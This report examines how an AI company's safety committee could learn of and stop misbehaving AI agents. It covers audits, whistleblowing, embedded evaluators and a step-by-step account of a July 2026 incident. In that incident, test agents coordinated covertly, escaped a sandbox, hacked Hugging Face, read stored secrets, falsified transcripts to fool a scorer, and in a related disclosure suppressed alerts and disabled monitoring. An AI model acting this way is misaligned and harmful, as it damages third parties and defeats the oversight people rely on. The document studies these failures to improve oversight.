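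An auditor does not have to judge whether a model is dangerous. A typical audit might compare the list of running systems with the list of monitored ones, or check whether staff followed the grading rules in a sample of 50 closed alerts. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, such checks need not discourage staff from taking initiative.

Schuett also discusses three drawbacks of audits. They add friction, which matters to a company racing its competitors. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their pay or what they audit. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice, which is harder in a field with few settled standards. The friction seems acceptable if auditors stick to checks like those above. Capture is the more serious objection, since a captured auditor gives the board false confidence.

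The WorldCom accounting scandal shows why direct access to the board matters. In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telecoms company, was looking into suspicious accounting entries. The finance chief, one of the people she reported to, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and about two weeks later WorldCom disclosed that it had wrongly booked $3.8 billion of expenses. The false entries went back five quarters, though, so even a determined auditor with access to the board found them late.

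At OpenAI, an internal auditor's reports on safety monitoring could easily go to the directors who run the business without reaching the SSC. The agreements with California and Delaware require an audit and risk committee on the company's board, though Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that it exists. The SSC belongs to the foundation, so it might not see an audit unless someone gives it a copy.

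### Employees and the law that protects them

Employees often know about a problem first, and some of the best information in the cases so far came from them. An employee in a hallway told OpenAI's directors about the GPT-4 test in India, and leaked documents revealed the size of Meta's cross-check programme. Both disclosures depended on someone taking a personal risk.

California's SB 53 helps protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

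The protection has gaps that matter to an ethics committee. The law may not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, or reports of the many anomalies that are too small to suggest a catastrophe. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, to people with authority over the employee and to covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, journalists or ethics committees, so someone who writes to an outside advisory board may have to rely on other laws or on the company's goodwill.

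Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel. Anyone who makes a report through it gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors may have to wait for the quarterly briefing, and the company can leave any officer or director accused in the report out of that briefing.

With these intervals, someone who reports a danger could receive several monthly updates before the directors hear about it. If "quarterly" means once in each calendar quarter, a company could brief its directors on 1 January and again on 30 June, so they would learn of a danger reported on 2 January 179 days later. A committee can avoid this delay by asking for a copy of each report on the day it arrives, with the reporter's name removed.

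The company still runs the channel, investigates the reports and writes the updates. Employees who suspect their own managers may not trust even an anonymous channel, because if only a few people knew what a report describes, its details could identify who sent it. A channel that goes directly to a committee member would be more independent, but the member would need staff to investigate the reports.

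### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to do more of this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound. The break-in came out of internal testing, and the risk depended on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model.

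An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluation on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and report incidents.

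Accenture, a consultancy, was the first partner Anthropic announced. Anthropic pays it for the work, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client's fees, but it helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

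A team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and sets a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This gives the team a stronger right to publish than most ethics committees have, although the company can presumably still end the arrangement.

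It is early to judge results, but METR had already shown what outsiders can find. In May 2026 it published a report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents in that report in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. The report came out two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and any member of the SSC could have read it and asked whether OpenAI's test environments were secure, without waiting for management to raise the subject.

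### OpenAI's more limited pilot

Sam Altman made a similar promise on the same day as Amodei, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

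Many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer worried about management therefore can't speak privately to an evaluator about it, which removes much of the value of having evaluators on site.

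OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

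In the pilot, OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps a committee because, if Apollo reports that it could not examine something, the committee at least knows where to send its own staff.

### Six days on site after the break-in

In the best-documented example of outside access, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the July break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms in unusual detail.

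The team agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July and published its report on 26 August. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the team concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded earlier trouble in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The team had seven questions to answer, one added at OpenAI's request. None covered OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

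OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated that, apart from omissions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked omission concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of AI computing that OpenAI supplied for free.

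METR had earlier described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder, and the two can be compared:

| Access METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board in the main week |
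| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The three investigators had six days to read 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. That meant about 72 a day each, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. The investigators found no sign that the agents had deliberately deceived them but could not rule it out.

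Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the same people next time. The objection to the scope is fair, since the investigation excluded subjects a committee most needs to know about, such as whether the safeguards work. The objection to the label is harder to assess, because the investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves and published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, including that some 700 agents had joined the attack. They also called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it may be one if later investigators get more time.

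Any committee could use one of the investigators' checks for missing records. OpenAI had selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell what the search had missed. After OpenAI supplied a larger set, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A committee's staff could test management's records the same way, by taking events from a separate source and counting how many also appear in the records.

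### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees willing to explain things to them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

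The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for it to end. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, they say, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

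The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets and may be unable to publish the details. Conduct that OpenAI tolerated in August may also have become a dismissible offence in October without anyone announcing the change.

The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This fear does not depend on whether the dismissals were justified. An employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluators won't know what they have missed. Outsiders can't easily measure this effect, and so far the main evidence for it is the researchers' own account.

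They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. The company kept METR and included it in the November pilot, but the limits on talking to employees are close to what they feared. They asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The SSC could reasonably require such rules, since they would protect secrets as well as the people who talk to evaluators. It could also ask to review any dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect, so that members could hear both sides while the person still has access to the evidence.

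### Regulators and courts

Authorities, unlike evaluators, can compel a company to produce documents and witnesses. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The California memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense. Kolter's account of the SSC's two formal delays became public only because he testified in a private lawsuit.

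This route is slow, and it can make people inside the company more guarded. California later sued over the July break-in, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. The SSC's members therefore have to consider that a frank question in an email could become evidence against their own organisation. They should still ask such questions, though some may prefer to ask by telephone.

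### Speed, independence and technical depth

No source rates well on every criterion. The ratings below are rough judgements, made assuming the company cooperates about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have so far.

| Source | Speed | Independence | Technical depth | How the company can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's own staff | Hours or days | High, if the committee hires and pays them | High, with the right hires | Restrict their access to logs |
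| Internal audit | Months | Moderate to high | Moderate | Influence budgets and careers |
| Employees | Minutes, or up to half a year through the legal channel | Varies, since their jobs are at risk | Very high, but often on one project only | Create fear or unclear rules |
| Embedded evaluators | Days or weeks | Moderate to high, depending on who pays | High within their scope | Narrow the scope or end the contract |
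| Invited investigators | Weeks after the event | Moderate | High within their scope | Choose the dates, data and questions |
| Regulators and courts | Months or years | Very high | Low without hired experts | Contest demands in court |

Only employees and the committee's own staff are likely to report quickly enough for the committee to stop an agent that is still misbehaving. Slower sources are better for discovering that a monitor has a gap or that a manager has been withholding information. A committee that can afford only one source should probably start with a small staff, because analysts can also follow up on what everyone else reports.

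Sources add less when they share a weakness. If the company's engineers, the committee's analysts and an embedded evaluator all read the same incomplete logs, all three will miss the same event. The committee would learn more from an employee who saw it, or from the organisation whose server the agent entered, than from a third reading of the logs.

The committee also needs to receive evaluators' findings directly. If members rely on an evaluator's public report, they see it on the same day as journalists, possibly after the evaluator has spent weeks discussing redactions with the company. A contract could instead require evaluators to call a named committee member as soon as they find something urgent, and to send the committee the unredacted report when they send it to management.

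## The OpenAI break-in of July 2026, step by step

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's staff had already noticed agents getting around their limits in late May, late June and early July. Together, they knew enough to stop the tests before the break-in. But some did not see how serious the behaviour was, and the leaders who handled the July case apparently did not know what others had found earlier.

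### A hacking test with unsolved tasks

Most of the events took place during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI left out the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

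All the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. They used it to leave one another messages and later to get onto the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead.

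### Three early signals

Agents started the message board on 12 May, during training, when one of them asked the others for a missing file. By 26 May some had also reached the internet. Around then an internal team noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and an agent using the board. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it concluded. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report on 26 August, OpenAI admits that the wider implications were "not yet understood". What the team noticed apparently did not reach the leaders who needed to know in July.

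On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They seem to have missed that agents had obtained administrator rights the day before. As far as the public knows, no one escalated the matter further.

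OpenAI has not explained this advice, but the alert may have looked normal because the test involved hacking. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, points out that the models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building". An engineer who expects hacking can easily accept "it's the hacking test" as a full explanation. Workload may also have contributed. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites four people who said OpenAI often runs several tests at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

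Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down that day, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. The tests restarted on 7 July.

This was a quick and sensible response to a security flaw. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They therefore fixed the software but did not address the agents' habit of working together to find a way out. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about a day after the restart, and had a new message board that afternoon.

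The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face started on a Saturday. OpenAI has not said that the timing made any difference.

In another case, OpenAI did pause a pre-release model after it got out of a sandbox and posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Staff may have found that escape easier to recognise as a problem because anyone could see the post.

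Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI nearly agrees, conceding in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer, given what responders knew on 27 June.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

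At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI noticed nothing during the attack. It had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests.

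The agents then went after OpenAI's own research systems, which finally set off an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, or 5:03 in the morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC. Much of the day's damage happened in between:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to the monitoring tool |
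| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limits for notifying staff and for ruling out a false alarm, responders should have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models had stopped, but on 29 July the company found another version still running and shut it down. A committee that had accepted the first report would have wrongly believed for six days that everything had stopped. Members who order a halt should ask how staff checked that nothing was still running.

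### How OpenAI linked its agents to the attack

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But a few days later, Reuters cited two people as saying that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. Staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish what had made them look. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without identifying any.

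The companies also seemed to disagree about when they first spoke. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters it was on or around 20 July. According to the technical report, OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Both accounts can be true if Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role.

The technical report also explains how OpenAI linked the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face. Nothing about the alert initially suggested a link. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

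OpenAI therefore detected the agents on its own network but needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm what they had done elsewhere. It is still unclear whether OpenAI staff searched the logs because of the alert, as the technical report suggests, or because of the announcement. Hugging Face might eventually have worked out who was responsible on its own. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

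The alert came a little over eight days after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI then took about a day to tell Hugging Face. Even this late detection was partly luck, because it depended on the agents also attacking OpenAI. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned about the break-in from Hugging Face. A committee member who knew about the message board could have read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and asked whether the agent was OpenAI's.

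### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues investigated mainly the week of the attack and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. They looked separately at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of these quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the results would be useful. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it.

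The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI said in its July statement that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They believed, however, that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not found the answer in the intended way.

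OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and passed, so the break-in gained them nothing.

The agents' motive affects what a committee should ask for. If agents only want to steal answers, a company can store the answers somewhere safer, but if they want to deceive whoever grades them, it also has to protect the records of what they did. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently as trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. The technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements may refer to different runs or different records, and a committee would need to find out what each one covers.

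A committee briefed on 21 July would probably have heard the first explanation. This is not a good reason to delay a first report, but members should expect the company to revise it.

### What the SSC is known to have heard

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on new controls in its research systems. It later said that the SSC was overseeing the company's review, and that OpenAI would go through the results with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

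It is not public whether the SSC heard anything earlier. The technical report describes regular updates to executives during the response but gives no date for the committee's first briefing. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, and asked the company to disclose this.

If the leaders of the July response did not understand the message board, they can hardly have warned the SSC about it. The committee seems unlikely to have learned of it from anyone else. It more plausibly heard about the compromise of 5 July, which responders had confirmed and treated as a security incident. JFrog heard about the flaw behind that compromise within a day.

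### Would either kind of report have worked?

Suppose OpenAI had sent its committee a monthly report on the first of each month. Suppose it had also had a rule that staff must tell the committee within 24 hours if agents get around a control. Each signal would then have reached the members on these dates:

| What staff noticed | Monthly report | Immediate report |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, about 26 May | 1 June, 40 days before the break-in began | 27 May, 45 days before |
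| Alert of 27 June | 1 July, 10 days before | 28 June, 13 days before |
| Compromise of Artifactory, 5 July | 1 August, 21 days after | 6 July, 5 days before |
| Alert of 19 July | 1 August, 21 days after | 20 July, 9 days after |

The monthly reports could have given members the first two signals in time. Even if each report took five days to prepare after the month ended, the second would have arrived on 5 July, six days before the break-in. It might also have shown members that agents were still using an unauthorised message board a month after a team had first noticed it, which no single alert showed. The leaders who dealt with the compromise on 5 July did not have this information.

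But staff would have had to include the signals in the report. The on-call staff had decided on 27 June that the run could continue, so they might well have logged the alert as minor, and could then have left it out of the report or counted it only in a total. The first failure was therefore in judging how important the alert was, and sending the same summaries every week would not have corrected that.

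Immediate reports have the same weakness if staff must send them only for "serious" events. Someone who saw no reason to stop the run would probably not have called a committee member. A rule based on what the agents did would have worked better, because the responders already knew that separate agents were communicating through an unauthorized channel.

A monthly report would have been useless for the break-in itself. Staff discovered OpenAI's involvement on 20 July, so the report would have reached members 12 days later, well after the company had told the public. An immediate report would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have brought the members in while responders were still securing OpenAI's own systems.

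The committee's best opportunity to act was probably between 5 and 7 July. The tests had already stopped, so keeping them paused for another week would have delayed OpenAI somewhat without interrupting anything. The committee would have needed an immediate report to act in time. Members could then have asked whether agents had done anything similar before, and a search should have turned up the alert of 27 June.

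The SSC might still have agreed to the restart, since the responders had found and repaired the flaw. It may also have lacked the authority to refuse, because its clearest power is over releases and these were internal tests. A company could settle this beforehand by requiring the committee's consent to restart a test after agents have escaped from it.

OpenAI calculates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well with unfamiliar behaviour. The responders on 27 June also had an alert, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue.

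### The revised escalation protocol

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol has four parts:

- severity levels that define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond
- a procedure for sorting and escalating concerns from monitors or employees
- a clearer list of the teams that must take part
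- rules on who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

On paper, these parts are a good match for what went wrong. OpenAI's examples for the first part include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff would have had a reason to escalate what they saw in May and June. The second and third parts could have brought those findings to the people who handled the compromise in July, and the fourth would have made someone responsible for the decision to restart.

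None of the four parts mentions the SSC. The technical report then describes the committee's general role in safety oversight and notes that the investigation and repairs have been subject to review through the company's governance processes. It does not specify whether staff must tell the committee about the next escape, or how soon. OpenAI may have such a rule in an unpublished document, and it could add one to the protocol in a single sentence.

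In August OpenAI was still developing the severity levels. Their usefulness will depend on where OpenAI sets them. If unauthorised messages between agents count as serious only once someone has found harm, an alert like the one on 27 June might again go no further than the on-call staff.

The protocol would do less about people who recognise a problem and keep quiet. OpenAI agents also targeted a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not directly answer the claim about executives. In a statement, the company called the case misalignment but did not say when it had learned of it.

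The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the case fits neither category. This makes it easier for a company to say nothing without missing a deadline. If the employees' account is right, staff already knew that the case mattered, so better severity levels would not have helped. An employee would have needed a way to tell the committee directly.

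### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta argues that this puts the public at risk and makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

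Monitoring is central to the case. The complaint, as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta also cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That ability is also a serious problem for the revised protocol, because most of its steps begin with an alert.

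Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He argued that nobody can know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been open enough.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

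Pusateri's reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems. Bonta also claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, and the reply is a weaker answer to that. If every leading developer has the same problem, each has more reason to expect it. METR had already described escapes from test environments in May.

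The signals of May and June will probably be very important in deciding what OpenAI could have foreseen. The company can argue that a few employees saw fragments and that nobody put them together in time. The state can answer that a company testing hacking agents should have had a way to do so. To decide, a court may need to see who received each alert and what they wrote about it. Those records could also show when the SSC first heard about the message board.

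## Whether a committee can constrain a highly capable system

An ethics committee cannot react as fast as an AI agent, but it can solve much of this problem by deciding in advance what will stop an agent and who may restart it. Committees find it harder to deal with risks that arise before a release, evidence that AI systems have written or summarised, and competitors who continue while one company stops. The heads of three leading developers now want outside checks as well.

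### Stopping first and asking the committee afterwards

A part-time committee cannot meet quickly enough to intervene in an incident that unfolds within hours. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after an alert. Meta's Oversight Board, by comparison, normally needs two days' notice for a remote meeting.

Members can instead agree in advance on a trigger for stopping a run, such as an agent getting around a network limit, and give on-call staff or software standing authority to stop it without contacting a member first. Only the committee can decide whether the run may resume, and members can take their time over that decision because the run is stopped.

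OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a critical alert within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is also working on software that ends a test if the people it pages do not respond, and on tools that halt every test of a given type across the company. None of its published plans gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a say in restarts.

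OpenAI has also tried the opposite default, in which work stays stopped until someone approves it. Right after the break-in, it paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume, and they appear to have approved the restarts themselves.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. If a restart needs the committee's consent, someone outside the project has to look at the evidence that containment is adequate. This also gives some real authority back to the members, because a manager who wants to restart has to show them why it is safe.

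If such a rule counts silence as approval after 48 hours, a manager only has to wait, and runs again continue by default. If silence never counts as approval, the committee needs a member on duty and a deputy, or a harmless run could stand idle over a holiday. The agent must also have no access to the software that ends runs, since OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

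### What each default costs

In the earlier example of a million runs a month, the monitor raised about 1,009 alerts, nine of them serious. Triage escalated 7.2 serious cases and about ten false alarms. Suppose triage takes 30 minutes and the committee takes two days to decide. A serious run does $200,000 of harm a day until someone stops it, and a stopped run costs $10,000 a day in idle computers and delayed work.

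| Rule | Harm after the alert | Cost of false stops | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until the committee orders a stop | $2.91 million | $0 | $2.91 million |
| Stop after triage, until the committee agrees to resume | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Stop at every alert, but let triage staff release false alarms | $0 | $408,000 | $408,000 |
| Stop at every alert, until the committee agrees to resume | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

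*The table leaves out serious runs that triage wrongly dismisses.*

"Stop until told to continue" is therefore less than a tenth as expensive as "continue until told to stop", but only if triage removes most of the false alarms first. If p is the probability that an alert is serious, H the daily harm from a serious run and S the daily cost of a stopped one, then stopping is the cheaper default when:

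p × H > (1 − p) × S

After triage, the probability that a run is serious is 42%, so stopping it does less expected damage than letting it continue if a serious run does more than about 1.4 times as much damage per day as a false stop. Before triage, the probability is 0.9%, and a serious run would have to do about 111 times as much damage. In the example it does 20 times as much, so stopping does less expected damage only after triage.

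The committee's speed does not appear in the formula. A slow committee prolongs the harm if runs continue by default and the idle time if they pause by default, so it makes both defaults worse without changing which is better. The members' slowness is therefore not a reason to let runs continue, although it is commonly given as one.

For more dangerous agents, stopping before triage can be worthwhile. If a serious run does $2 million of harm a day, the second rule costs $500,000 a month and the third still costs $408,000. An agent may also do most of its damage in the first few minutes, whereas the example spreads the harm evenly.

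Stopping is not always safe, though. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort urgent cases could hurt patients by switching it off, so it needs a backup procedure before it adopts this rule. False stops also annoy engineers, who may ask for a looser trigger after losing ten runs in a month. Some of those requests will be reasonable, and the committee should decide on them itself after reviewing a list of the false stops.

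With about 17 cases a month, the committee would have to rule on a restart roughly every other day. One member on duty could handle ordinary cases, and the full committee could deal with escapes and repeated failures.

### Risks that arise before a release

The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release. But OpenAI attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so there was no release to halt.

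Safeguards also tend to be weaker at this stage. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that research work often lacks the protections it puts on its products. For example, customers can use a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, but OpenAI's own tests lacked this check. Preliminary experiments suggest that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July incident.

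The same problem can arise when outsiders run the tests. On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute began a routine cybersecurity test in a closed environment that imitated real networks. Models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond what the testers had allowed. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI has since called for stop conditions and clearer rules on notification and escalation in such tests.

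Internal use carries other risks. If a developer uses a model to help build the next one, a hidden fault could spread to later models before the public has seen any of them. A few people with sole access to a very capable system might also gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing.

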